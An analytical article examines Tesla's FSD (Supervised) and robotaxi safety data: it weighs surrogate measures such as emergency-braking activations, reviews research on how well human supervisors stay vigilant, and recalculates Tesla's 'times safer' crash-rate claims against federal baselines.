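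Chance doesn't explain the disagreement. On all four road classes, the AEB ratio falls below the 95% interval for the major-collision ratio, though only narrowly on arterials. Differences in drivers or weather are also unlikely to explain the whole gap, because both ratios come from the same two fleets and would share most of that bias.

Minor collisions are a much better surrogate. Their ratio lies within the interval for major collisions on every road class, and they are about three times as common. This supports choosing a surrogate as close to the outcome as possible, even if it takes longer to collect enough events.

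Tesla also reports harsher manoeuvres for June to September 2025, split only into highways and other roads:

| Measure (FSD ÷ hand-driven) | Highway | Other roads |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of 3 m/s² or more | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Horn use | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Braking of 3 m/s² or more | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Cornering of 3 m/s² or more | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Major collisions, January to October | 0.55 | 0.45 |

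On highways, the system looks about 18 times better than manual driving when measured by hard acceleration, 2.3 times better by hard cornering and 1.8 times better by major collisions. Horn use is weak evidence about the software, since only the person at the wheel can sound the horn. Indicator use, which Tesla also counts, was 7% higher with the system than in manual driving on highways and almost the same elsewhere.

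Hard cornering comes closest to the collision figures, but with this many measures, one was likely to match by chance. The match was weaker among European customers. Alvarez reports that by late August, hard swerves were 7.6 times less frequent with the system, while collisions were 4.1 times less frequent.

### Why the measures disagree

Hard braking often shows that a human driver noticed something late. Software can brake gently because engineers trained it to drive smoothly, not because it notices hazards sooner. Stopping from 50 km/h takes 33.3 m at 2.9 m/s² and 31.1 m at 3.1 m/s². If hard braking is counted from 3 m/s², a person who brakes at the higher rate at every red light logs an event each time, while software that brakes at the lower rate logs none, though the danger is almost the same. Off the highway, people driving Teslas manually brake at 3 m/s² or more about once every 61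 miles, or roughly 21,600 times for each major collision. Most of those events must be routine stops, so removing them does little for safety.

Missed hazards have the opposite effect. FSD (Supervised) and AEB both depend on the car's cameras, so if the cameras miss an object, neither system may respond. The car then hits the object without braking first, and the collision is the first event it records. Such failures would raise the number of collisions per AEB activation, as in the table. They are probably more common on local roads, where pedestrians emerge from behind parked cars, but Tesla's figures don't show how often they happen.

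There is also an explanation more favourable to Tesla. AEB mostly concerns what is in front of the car, while the collision count includes cases in which another driver hits the Tesla from behind or from the side. Suppose that forward collisions make up a share *p* of hand-driven collisions on local roads and fall as much as AEB activations do, while all other collisions stay the same:

0.60 = 0.16 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.48

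If only about half of the collisions were forward collisions, AEB activations could track those perfectly and still overstate the total gain. The same calculation puts the forward share at 61% on highways and urban collectors, and 86% on arterials. Collision counts by type would show whether these shares are right.

How well AEB activations stand in for crashes depends on the type of collision. In October and November 2025, Tesla recorded 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes with FSD (Supervised) and 528 in 106 million manual ones, a rate ratio of 0.01. The ratio for AEB activations in the same lane changes was 0.18. AEB activations therefore understate the reduction in collisions, presumably because the danger in a lane change often comes from the side.

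Supervising drivers also lower the count of AEB activations by taking over early. The owners' tracker's latest rate is one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, or about 513 per million. Cars using the system had 35 AEB activations per million miles in 2025. If one in ten of those disengagements prevented an AEB activation, the software's rate without those takeovers would be 86 per million, and its ratio to hand driving would rise from 0.19 to 0.46. Takeovers prevent collisions too, but probably fewer of them, since many of the worst collisions involve hazards that the driver hasn't noticed either.

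Data from Tesla's European test fleet support this explanation. Tesla trains its test drivers to intervene as little as possible, and says their data therefore show the system's true performance. On highways, arterials and urban collectors, their AEB rates were 70% to 97% below those of customers driving by hand. On local roads, the rate was 4.5% higher, with 37 activations in about 54,000 miles. The hand-driven rate would have produced 35 activations, and 0.16 times that rate, the ratio in North America, would have produced about six. Tesla points out that the sample is small and mixes software versions, and the activations were bunched together, so the true rate could be well above or below the hand-driven one. Even so, 37 activations are hard to reconcile with a fall as large as the one among North American customers.

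### Finding problems before the crashes

Despite these faults, surrogates give a usable signal long before collisions do. Tesla's three European updates, as Alvarez reports them for June and July and Alvarez for August, show how much sooner they settle. The figures give how many times less frequent each event was with the system than by hand:

| Data up to (2026) | AEB activations | Hard braking | Hard swerves | Collisions |
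|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | 14.9 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| 26 July | 13.4 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 5.2 |
| 24 August | 13.8 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 4.1 |

The AEB figure barely moved, while the collision figure, which is based on at most 12 collisions, rose by half and then fell back. But the AEB figure settled at more than three times the collision figure. More miles won't close that gap, because they make a surrogate more precise without making it a better measure of collisions.

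Surrogates are more reliable for comparing a system with its own recent past, because the software, cameras and AEB settings stay mostly the same. By the earlier calculation, detecting a release that doubled major collisions on urban collectors would take about 32 million miles. AEB activations there are 115 times as common as major collisions, so a doubling of activations would be detectable after about 280,000 miles if they followed the Poisson model. Activations actually vary about eight times as much from day to day as that model predicts, which raises the distance to 2.3 million miles, still less than two days of driving at the 2025 pace.

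Road authorities use hard braking in the same way. *Framework for Highway Traffic Profiling using Connected Vehicle Data* describes an intersection in Indiana where engineers changed the signals so that drivers could turn left only on a green arrow. Hard braking fell by 14%, which gave the engineers an early result. Such reviews typically use three to five years of crash data.

A jump in AEB activations after an update would be a good reason to pause the rollout and review the recordings. A steady count is weaker evidence that the update is safe, because the count could stay the same even if the new release missed more objects. Analysts could correct part of the bias by using the software's own conversion rates, such as one major collision per 94 activations on local roads, instead of those for human drivers. But whenever an update changed how the car brakes, they would have to wait for more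 collisions to recalculate those rates.

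## What changes when a human has to supervise?

Tesla's figures for FSD (Supervised), from AEB activations to airbag deployments, all come from cars with a person watching the road. The crash rate therefore measures the software and its supervisor together and doesn't show how much each contributes.

### A crash rate for the pair

Leave aside the crashes that other drivers cause. A supervised car then crashes when the software makes a dangerous mistake and the supervisor fails to correct it:

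crashes per mile = dangerous software errors per mile × share the supervisor misses

Suppose the software alone would have 20 major collisions per million miles, and supervisors miss 2% of the errors that would cause them. The supervised car then has 0.4 major collisions per million miles. If an update cuts the software's own rate to 5, but supervisors who have come to trust it now miss 10% of the errors, the supervised car's rate rises 25%, to 0.5.

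Nobody has published real values for the two terms, but the owners' tracker allows a rough guess for 2025. On version 13.2.9 it recorded one critical disengagement per 395 miles, or about 2,530 per million. If one in 100 of those prevented a major collision, supervisors prevented about 25 per million miles. Cars using the system had 0.20 per million, so supervisors missed:

0.20 ÷ (25.3 + 0.20) = 0.8%

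If supervisors had missed 2% of errors, the crash rate would have been 0.51, the same as for hand-driven Teslas. On these assumptions, the whole gap between the system and hand driving depends on supervisors missing about one error in 130 instead of one in 50. The "one in 100" is a guess, but the crash rate would be very sensitive to supervisors' attention with any similar figure.

### Watching is harder than doing

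In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published a study of how long people can keep watch, prompted by radar operators missing signals during the war. His volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and responded to its occasional double steps. The task was easy, but they missed more of them after the first half hour.

Driving by hand involves constant small tasks that keep a person engaged. Supervising removes most of those tasks, and it also gives the driver less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial control rooms in 1983. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to deal with failures, which are the hardest part of the job and happen too rarely for the operator to stay good at handling them.

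The tracker's figures imply that someone driving 12,000 miles a year would get to practise taking over in about 94 critical disengagements with version 10.12.2 and about six with version 14.

Drivers can also fail to intervene while watching the road. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues, mostly at Volvo Cars, reported test-track experiments in which 76 people supervised a highly reliable assistance system for about 30 minutes. The car ahead then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the system didn't respond. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had told them about the system's limits and reminders had kept their eyes forward and their hands on the wheel. Most likely, those drivers expected the car to act. People may take more chances on a test track than on a road, but a monitor that checks only eyes and hands would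 have rated these drivers as attentive.

### Regaining control

Researchers measure takeover time from the moment a system asks the driver to take control until the driver steers or brakes. Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to take over at 70 mph with no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds for people who had been reading, and the slowest took almost 26 seconds. A car at 70 mph covers 85 m in 2.7 seconds and 190 m in 6.1.

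Most of these experiments include an alarm, which a Level 2 driver often won't get. Software that fails to recognise a parked truck can't warn the driver about it, so the driver must notice the failure before taking over. The driver also has to judge whether the software will brake late or not at all, and waiting to find out leaves less time to react.

A human takeover doesn't always prevent a crash, even when the human is paid to be ready to take over. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, analysed 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles for NHTSA, some with a safety driver aboard and some without. In sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, the automated car hit the other vehicle in 9 of 272 cases when the software was driving at impact, and in 8 of 24 when a safety driver had deliberately switched the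 software off shortly before. Safety drivers usually take over because something is already going wrong, so the takeovers didn't necessarily cause those eight crashes.

A system's design affects how willing people are to step in. Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise stop lane centring when the driver steers, while Ford's and Nissan's systems keep it on as the driver adjusts the car's position within the lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 owners who watched videos of awkward highway situations. When the video showed a pickup and trailer weaving in the next lane, owners of the Ford and Nissan systems were 48% less likely than the Tesla and GM owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Mueller, who led the study, suggests drivers may hesitate to intervene if they have to switch the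 system back on each time. The survey recorded what people think they would do, and owners of different brands may differ in other ways.

### How attention changes with use

Two studies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) filmed Tesla owners in ordinary driving and can seem to contradict each other. In 2019, Lex Fridman and colleagues reported on 21 cars that covered 323,384 miles, about 35% of them on Autopilot. They reviewed 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off and concluded that drivers stayed "functionally vigilant", meaning they still noticed trouble and took over in time. In 2021, Alberto Morando and colleagues compared where drivers looked just before and just after they switched Autopilot off, in 290 cases. Drivers looked at the road less, and at things unrelated to driving more, while Autopilot was still on.

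Drivers may look away more and still catch nearly every problem, because most problems develop slowly enough for them to respond. The 2019 study is too small to show what happens when problems develop faster. Its drivers covered about 112,000 miles on Autopilot, and hand-driven Teslas have one major collision about every 1.97 million miles, so even a large increase in risk would probably not have produced a crash in the study.

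A 2021 IIHS study followed 20 volunteers as they got used to driving cars with driver assistance over a month. By the end, those using Volvo's Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely as at the beginning to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, and the volunteers were split between two models of car.

In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people each drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Over time, fewer warnings escalated because drivers learned to respond to the first one. But they also did more things unrelated to driving in the seconds around a warning, and took their hands off the wheel again sooner once it stopped. Fewer escalated warnings can therefore mean that drivers have learned the timing of the reminders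 without becoming more attentive.

Reminders work better when they come early and get harder to ignore. IIHS wants a system to give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging. The system should add a third kind or start an emergency procedure within 20 seconds, and begin slowing down within 35. At 70 mph, a car travels 313 m in 10 seconds. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor overall, including both of Tesla's, and none met all the requirements for monitoring the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving did almost as well as the best systems on attention reminders, and its ratings predate the software from the December 2023 recall. Current versions also watch the driver through the cabin camera, so the 2024 results for Autopilot don't apply directly to them.

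### Tesla's evidence on attention

Tesla argues that supervising tires drivers less than driving does. Its driver monitoring system detected 701 fatigue events in 1.58 million highway miles with FSD (Supervised), or one every 2,250 miles, and 2,744 in 2.05 million miles driven by hand, or one every 750. The rate with FSD was 0.33 times the rate by hand (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.36). That interval treats events as independent, but one tired driver can set off several. Even with ten times the variance, the interval would be 0.26 to 0.43, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

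Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and Tesla's figures don't adjust for time of day. Suppose fatigue events were ten times as common per mile at night, and 2% of the miles with the system on were at night. For that alone to produce a threefold difference, *x*, the night-time share of the hand-driven miles, would have to satisfy:

1 + 9*x* = 3 × (1 + 9 × 0.02), which gives *x* = 28%

That difference is far larger than seems likely on the same kind of road, so at least some of the effect is probably real.

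The effect's meaning is less clear. Tesla's drowsiness feature looks for "fatigued driving patterns", and if drifting within the lane is one of them, software that steers steadily would hide it. Warnings for looking away could also rouse a sleepy supervisor before the monitor records an event. The fatigue figures are good evidence that supervising doesn't put people to sleep, but they don't measure whether people are watching for the software's mistakes, since a driver can be wide awake and reading messages.

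Tesla tracked where drivers looked in the five seconds before 28,307 lane changes in Europe, 16,013 of them with FSD (Supervised) and 12,294 by hand. It counted a driver as passing the check if they looked at least once at a side mirror, side window, rear-view mirror or the car's screen.

| Lane change | At least one check, by hand | At least one check, with FSD (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 90.7% | 92.4% |
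| To the right | 81.4% | 91.8% |

For lane changes to the right, the share with no check at all fell from 18.6% in manual driving to 8.2% under supervision. Tesla reads this as strong evidence against complacency. But the drivers were in Tesla's engineering vehicles, and Tesla trains its engineering drivers to use the system. Tesla says a separate submission on ride-along drives, with people who aren't trained safety drivers, gave consistent results. Counting a look at the screen as a check also makes the test easier to pass, since drivers look at it for other reasons. Someone changing lanes by hand may have checked more than five seconds earlier, when deciding to move, while a supervisor may look only after the indicator comes on.

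Tesla has measured distraction among ordinary customers by counting warnings from its driver monitor. The monitor warned the driver in the seven seconds before 2.5% of 513 million lane changes by FSD (Supervised) in North America, and prompted the driver to look at the road before 0.6%. Tesla concludes from this that distraction is rare. But the monitor warns only after it detects a lapse, so the true share of inattentive drivers must be higher, and the IIHS study shows that people learn to avoid warnings. There is also no comparable figure for manual driving.

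Tesla's data make it unlikely that most supervisors are drowsy or ignore lane changes. But the crash rate depends on the small share of errors that supervisors miss, and an average over thousands of routine lane changes can't measure that share. A better test would put customers of the current system on a closed track and insert rare, harmless failures after hours of uneventful driving, rather than the half hour that Victor's team used.

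### Taking the supervisor away

Tesla has begun running the software without a supervisor. Its robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and from 22 January 2026 Tesla began removing the monitors. The early record looked poor. According to Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, the fleet had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January, or one every 57,000. Tesla's own figure for an average American driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles:

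800,000 ÷ 229,000 = 3.5 expected collisions

14 ÷ 3.5 = 4.0

The arithmetic is right, but the two figures count different kinds of crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report a crash if an automated system of Level 3 or above was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash caused property damage above a set threshold or one of several more serious outcomes. Reversing into a post at 2 mph can cause enough damage to require a federal report, but not the 8 km/h (5 mph) speed change that Tesla requires to count a minor collision.

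Gioino describes the five crashes from December and January. Two were reversing contacts at 1 and 2 mph, which can't have met Tesla's definition. One was an impact with a fixed object at 17 mph, which almost certainly did. The other two involved a bus and a heavy truck, and whether they qualified depends on how fast those vehicles were moving. So between one and three of the five met the definition. If the same share holds for all 14 crashes, roughly 3 to 8 would qualify, against 3.5 expected, a ratio between 0.8 and 2.4. Five crashes are a small sample for this correction, but they are enough to show that "four times worse" is not a reliable measurement.

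Gioino also compares the robotaxis with a benchmark of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which makes their crash rate look more than eight times as high. Using the rate for crashed vehicles instead, 3.32 per million miles, gives 2.7 expected crashes and a ratio of about 5. That ratio is still too high because police reports miss many minor bumps.

Other differences bias the comparison in both directions. The 800,000 miles are paid miles, which exclude any empty trips between passengers, so the true crash rate is lower. Collisions are also more frequent per mile on Austin's streets than on the national mix of roads, which includes freeways. But every car carried a safety monitor, who may have prevented crashes that the software would have had alone. So the early robotaxi record again measures software and a human supervisor together, in this case an employee.

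Federal data can't establish how robotaxis compare with FSD (Supervised) in customers' cars either. For Level 2 systems such as FSD, NHTSA asks for reports only of crashes in which someone dies or is taken to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is struck. A robotaxi touching a post at 2 mph enters the records, but a customer's car doing the same would not. NHTSA also warns that it doesn't adjust any of the counts for mileage.

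### The driverless record so far

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), by a critic of Tesla who writes as Motorhead, has the fullest recent count. It lists 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data since July 2025, 19 with safety monitors and 24 without. The cars without monitors covered nearly 2 million miles through September, or about one reported crash every 83,000 miles.

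Crashes of the driverless cars seem to be growing more slowly than their mileage, contrary to Motorhead's argument that crashes are growing faster. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that the cars reached their first million miles in early September. They had been in 18 crashes by then. They drove almost another million miles in September and had six crashes. If the crash rate had been constant, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Late reports could still raise September's count, and the miles may have become easier or harder as the fleet expanded to new cities.

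The software bears little or no fault in many of these crashes. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* that a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla in both incidents in the mid-June to mid-July filings. The pattern is common across the industry. In Espeland's data, another vehicle hit the automated car in 94% of same-direction sideswipes and 95% of reversing crashes. These crashes should stay in the robotaxi count because human benchmarks include them too.

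Tesla's own account is much more favourable. In July its AI chief cited "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Motorhead counts about three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so the claim depends on what Tesla counts as notable. The Chinese site DoNews summarised Tesla's first robotaxi safety report in *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). The report covers 4.99 million km (3.1 million miles) up to 18 October and lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit.

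Motorhead, using federal data, counts a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. The disagreement may be over definitions. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises a federal report from Dallas in September, filed as a minor injury with hospitalisation. The car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a rider later said they had sought medical care. Tesla might reasonably leave this crash out of a list of injury crashes, but its report should say so.

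Airbag deployments are less open to interpretation, and they can be compared with Tesla's other figures. The table counts each deployment as a major collision and shows how likely it would be to drive 3.1 million miles without one.

| Benchmark | Major collisions per million miles | Expected in 3.1 million miles | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, from police data (Tesla's estimate) | 1.3 | 4 | 2% |
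| Hand-driven Teslas, urban collectors | 0.76 | 2.4 | 9% |
| FSD (Supervised), urban collectors | 0.38 | 1.2 | 30% |

The clean record is good evidence that the robotaxis have fewer airbag crashes than Tesla's estimate for human drivers. It is weaker evidence that they have fewer than people driving modern Teslas by hand, and it can't show whether removing the supervisor made the cars safer or more dangerous. More miles will quickly improve the comparison with hand-driven Teslas. The fleet drove 558,000 driverless miles in its best week (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). At that pace, it would have needed less than two more weeks to reach the 3.9 million clean miles that would rule out the hand-driven rate.

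The robotaxis' record also limits how bad the software can be on its own. By the rule of three, 3.1 million miles without an airbag deployment implies a rate of at most 0.97 per million miles, with 95% confidence. Owners using version 14 have about 513 critical disengagements per million miles. If the robotaxis ran the same software on the same roads, at most one critical disengagement in about 530 could have prevented a major collision, far fewer than the one in 100 assumed for 2025. Most critical disengagements would then be precautionary, as Tesla's supporters have long said.

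But the robotaxis use a modified version of the software, drive in areas that Tesla has chosen, and still have human help. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) reports that Tesla lets remote operators drive a car at under 10 mph to move it out of a compromising position. Motorhead found five crashes while a remote operator was driving, and in four of them the car had first stopped or been unable to go on. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) notes that every takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, which is inevitable because a takeover without a crash would not produce a crash report.

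Remote help matters most when the driverless record is used to judge customers' cars. A robotaxi that gets stuck can stop and wait for someone to move it. A customer's car can get stuck on any road in the country, in any weather, and its owner has to deal with it. A clean robotaxi record in a few cities is therefore evidence about driverless operation in those cities with remote help available. To extend that evidence to unsupervised driving everywhere, Tesla would need to break down the miles, crashes and remote interventions by driving conditions.

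## How were the "times safer" figures calculated?

Tesla advertises FSD (Supervised) as several times safer than the average driver. By November 2026, according to Motorhead, the company was advertising nine times fewer major collisions. Each figure is the number of miles Teslas cover per crash with the system on, divided by the number the average US vehicle covers per crash. Tesla has changed how it calculates both numbers since 2018.

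### The quarterly Autopilot reports

Tesla's first quarterly safety report covered the third quarter of 2018. InsideEVs gives its figures as one crash every 3.35 million miles with Autopilot, one every 1.92 million without it, and one every 481,000 for the country as a whole:

3,350,000 ÷ 481,000 = 7.0 times

The table also includes later figures from InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021* and *Check Out Tesla's FSD Beta Crash Stats*, TechCrunch's *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

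| Figures from | System | Miles per crash with the system | Miles per crash, US average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2018 | Autopilot | 3.35 million | 481,000 | 7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2021 | Autopilot | 4.41 million | 484,000 | 9.1 |
| 2023 | FSD Beta, an early version of FSD (Supervised) | 3.2 million | 600,000 | 5.3 |
| November 2025, non-highway roads | FSD (Supervised) | 2.9 million | 505,000 | 5.7 |
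| February 2026, all roads | FSD (Supervised) | 5.3 million | 660,000 | 8.0 |

In the Autopilot reports, a Tesla crash counted only if an airbag or other active restraint deployed. The US average used for comparison at the time was close to the rate for all police-reported crashes, one per 533,000 miles in 2024. Tesla now rejects that baseline for major collisions because about 72% of police-reported crashes involve only property damage.

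The US figure seems to have counted crashes instead of crashed vehicles, which would have lowered Tesla's ratio. With the 2024 rate of 3.32 crashed vehicles per million miles, the US average would be about 300,000 miles per crashed vehicle, and the 2018 ratio would be 11.

Tesla also revised its old figures in January 2023, after finding that they included events without a restraint deployment, double counting and invalid mileage records. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compared the two versions and found that Autopilot's crash rate fell by 3.6% on average, while the rate for hand-driven Teslas changed much more. For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla originally reported 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles for hand-driven cars with active safety features and 102.2 for those without them. The revision merged the two groups and gave a combined rate of 101.6.

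That is hard to explain, because automatic emergency braking (AEB) is on by default in Teslas. A study of cars at service departments found that owners had left 93% of such systems on. Most hand-driven miles should therefore be in the group with active safety features, and the combined rate should be close to 48.8. The revision raised Autopilot's advantage over hand driving in that quarter from 2.0 times to 4.7 times. Goodall considers an unusual classification rule and missing data as explanations, but Tesla published too little to decide between them.

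In *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*, Tesla defends its Autopilot figures, citing one crash every 4.85 million miles in the last quarter of 2022, and calls it "morally indefensible not to make these systems available" to more people. This argument depends on Autopilot being the cause of the low crash rate, but comparing mostly highway miles with all American driving can't show that.

### The November 2025 method

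In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car on FSD was "10x safer". Reuters found that this figure combined FSD with Autopilot. In November Tesla began publishing figures for FSD (Supervised) alone, and Musk showed shareholders a chart with the claim "85% less crashes", or about 6.7 times fewer (1 ÷ 0.15).

The new method covers North American driving over the latest 12 months. Tesla attributes a collision to the system if it was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, whoever was at fault.

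Tesla builds the US average from two federal sources. The Federal Highway Administration supplies the total mileage of all vehicles. NHTSA's Crash Investigation Sampling System supplies an estimate of how many vehicles were in police-reported crashes from which a tow truck removed at least one passenger vehicle. Drive Tesla Canada gives the February 2026 totals, which are enough to rebuild the headline:

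FSD (Supervised): 4.4 billion miles ÷ 830 major collisions = 5.3 million miles

US average: 3.3 trillion miles ÷ 5 million vehicles = 660,000 miles

5,300,000 ÷ 660,000 = 8.0 times

The evidence Tesla compiled for European regulators covers only 1.91 billion miles driven with the system over ten months of 2025, presumably because it includes only part of the fleet. Its rate of 0.20 major collisions per million miles is close to the 0.19 here.

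Much of the eightfold advantage of cars using FSD (Supervised) over Tesla's US average is not due to that software. Teslarati (2026) reports 2,175,763 miles per major collision for Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, which is already 3.3 times Tesla's US average. Cars using FSD (Supervised) go 2.4 times as far per collision as those hand-driven Teslas, and multiplying the two ratios gives the eightfold advantage.

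Tesla's separate figures for highways and for minor collisions rest on less evidence than they seem to. Federal data don't divide roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla took the relationship between highway and other crash rates among manually driven Teslas and applied it to the national average. It did the same for minor collisions. Both US averages therefore assume that other cars' crashes follow the same pattern as Teslas'. If active safety features turn some of what would have been major collisions into minor ones, Teslas will have more minor collisions for each major one than older cars do, and Tesla's estimate of the US average for minor collisions will be too high.

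The scaling may also explain a mismatch that Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data*. Off the highway, Teslas built before 2014 went 776,000 miles per major collision, compared with a scaled estimate of 505,000 for the US average. Koopman argues that this undermines Tesla's use of those cars as a stand-in for the average vehicle, which is about as old.

In its November figures, Tesla claimed seven times fewer major collisions overall with FSD (Supervised). The ratio was 5.9 on highways, based on the mileages Koopman quotes, and 5.7 elsewhere. The overall ratio can be higher than both only because the two groups drove different mixes of roads, and the miles with FSD (Supervised) include a larger share of highway driving.

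### Changing one step at a time

The next table starts from the February 2026 calculation and changes a single step in each row.

| Change | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Tesla's method, unchanged | 8.0 |
| Count only airbag crashes in the US average | 2.7 |
| Compare with hand-driven Teslas that have active safety features | 2.4 |
| Compare with hand-driven Teslas without them | 6.2 |
| Add 10% to the system's collisions, for a longer time window | 7.3 |
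| Add fatal crashes at the US rate, as if Tesla had recorded none | 7.4 |
| Assume police miss 32% of the US crashes | 11.8 |

The largest correction is for severity. The federal count includes many vehicles towed after crashes too mild to set off an airbag, as well as vehicles that drove away from a crash in which another one needed towing. A Tesla counts only if its own restraints deployed. Tesla chose the tow-away sample because it matches major collisions better than all police-reported crashes or fatal crashes do. That is true, but the sample also records airbag deployments, which Tesla could have used.

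Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, redid the comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups. The tenfold advantage of Teslas using driver assistance fell to about threefold. Two other traffic-safety researchers checked the calculation and agreed with it. Benedetti warned that this doesn't mean FSD is three times safer than the average driver, because the comparison has other flaws.

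The correction changes only the US average, so it should also apply to the 2026 figures. It raises that average to about 2 million miles per airbag crash, nearly the same as the 2.18 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The older Teslas, at 855,000 miles, would then have airbag crashes 2.3 times as often as the average vehicle. Either those cars and their owners have unusually bad records, or the federal sample misses some airbag crashes, in which case the threefold figure is too low.

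Vehicle age is harder to correct for. Teslas average 4.1 years old and US vehicles 12.8, according to S&P Global Mobility data cited by Reuters, and newer cars of most makes have automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring. Hand-driven Teslas with active safety features go 2.5 times as far per major collision as older Teslas without them. As a rough estimate, if the age gap between Teslas and the average US vehicle made the same difference, the corrected ratio of 2.7 would shrink to about 1.1.

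That is probably too harsh, because it would mean that Teslas driven by hand have airbag crashes more than twice as often as other new cars, and Koopman calls their insurance record for injury claims only "lackluster". Old and new Teslas also differ in who drives them and where, so age doesn't explain all of the 2.5.

### Five seconds or thirty

Federal rules require a company to report a qualifying crash if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of it. Tesla says its five-second window allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take over. Koopman replies that people can take much longer when something unexpected happens. In Eriksson and Stanton's non-emergency test, half of the drivers who were reading took more than six seconds to take over. If a driver took over from a system that had made an error and crashed eight seconds later, Tesla would count the crash as hand-driven.

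Tesla hasn't published how many collisions fall between the two limits, but the federal files allow a rough check. Motorhead counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance from January to September 2026, 414 of them off the highway. Tesla owners were driving more than 20 million miles a day with FSD (Supervised) early in the year. At that pace, and at Tesla's published crash rate:

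20 million × 273 days = 5.46 billion miles

5.46 billion ÷ 5.3 million = 1,030 expected major collisions

The federal count uses the longer window and includes Autopilot, so it should be higher than Tesla's, but it is slightly lower. If the five-second rule excluded as many crashes as it counted, the federal total would be around 2,000, so the rule is unlikely to explain much of the eightfold figure. This check isn't fully independent because Tesla supplies both sets of data. The counts also aren't fully comparable, because some of the miles were outside the United States and Tesla's major collisions include those that triggered restraints other than airbags.

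The same files show a less favourable trend. Based on Motorhead's percentages, airbag crashes rose from about 350 in the first nine months of 2025 to 950 in the same period of 2026, a factor of 2.7. Teslarati projected in February that annual mileage with the system would grow from 4.25 billion to about 10 billion, a factor of 2.4. Crashes may therefore be growing somewhat faster than miles. Part of the difference could come from more difficult driving conditions, since the non-highway share of miles rose from 36% to 42% between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. The advertised multiple may have kept rising because a 12-month average is slow to reflect recent changes.

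### Crashes that send no data

Tesla's cars report their collisions automatically, but a crash can destroy the equipment that does this. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data. Tesla acknowledges in its report that poor mobile coverage and damage to communication systems can affect what data it captures.

The lost data probably has little effect on the major-collision figure. Nationally, about 0.017 vehicles per million miles are in fatal crashes, so 4.4 billion miles at the average rate would produce about 75 such vehicles. Adding all of them to the 830 lowers the ratio only to 7.4. Hand-driven Teslas lose data in the same way, which further reduces the bias when Tesla compares cars within its own fleet.

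For deaths, the gap could matter much more, because the missing crashes are the most severe ones. Tesla's safety report doesn't give a death rate, yet the company says FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year, about 82% of the roughly 39,200 people killed on US roads in 2024. As Reuters points out, the estimate assumes that a Tesla using FSD replaces every US vehicle, including freight trucks and motorcycles. It also assumes that deaths would fall by about as much as Tesla claims airbag crashes do.

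Outsiders can do little to check individual cases. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla accounts for about 85% of the driver-assistance crash reports that carmakers file with NHTSA, nearly 4,000 in all. Tesla redacts the description of what happened in 99.9% of them as confidential business information, along with the software version. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost no descriptions. Lambert has been matching the remaining details, such as the city, the time and the car's speed, with local news of fatal crashes.

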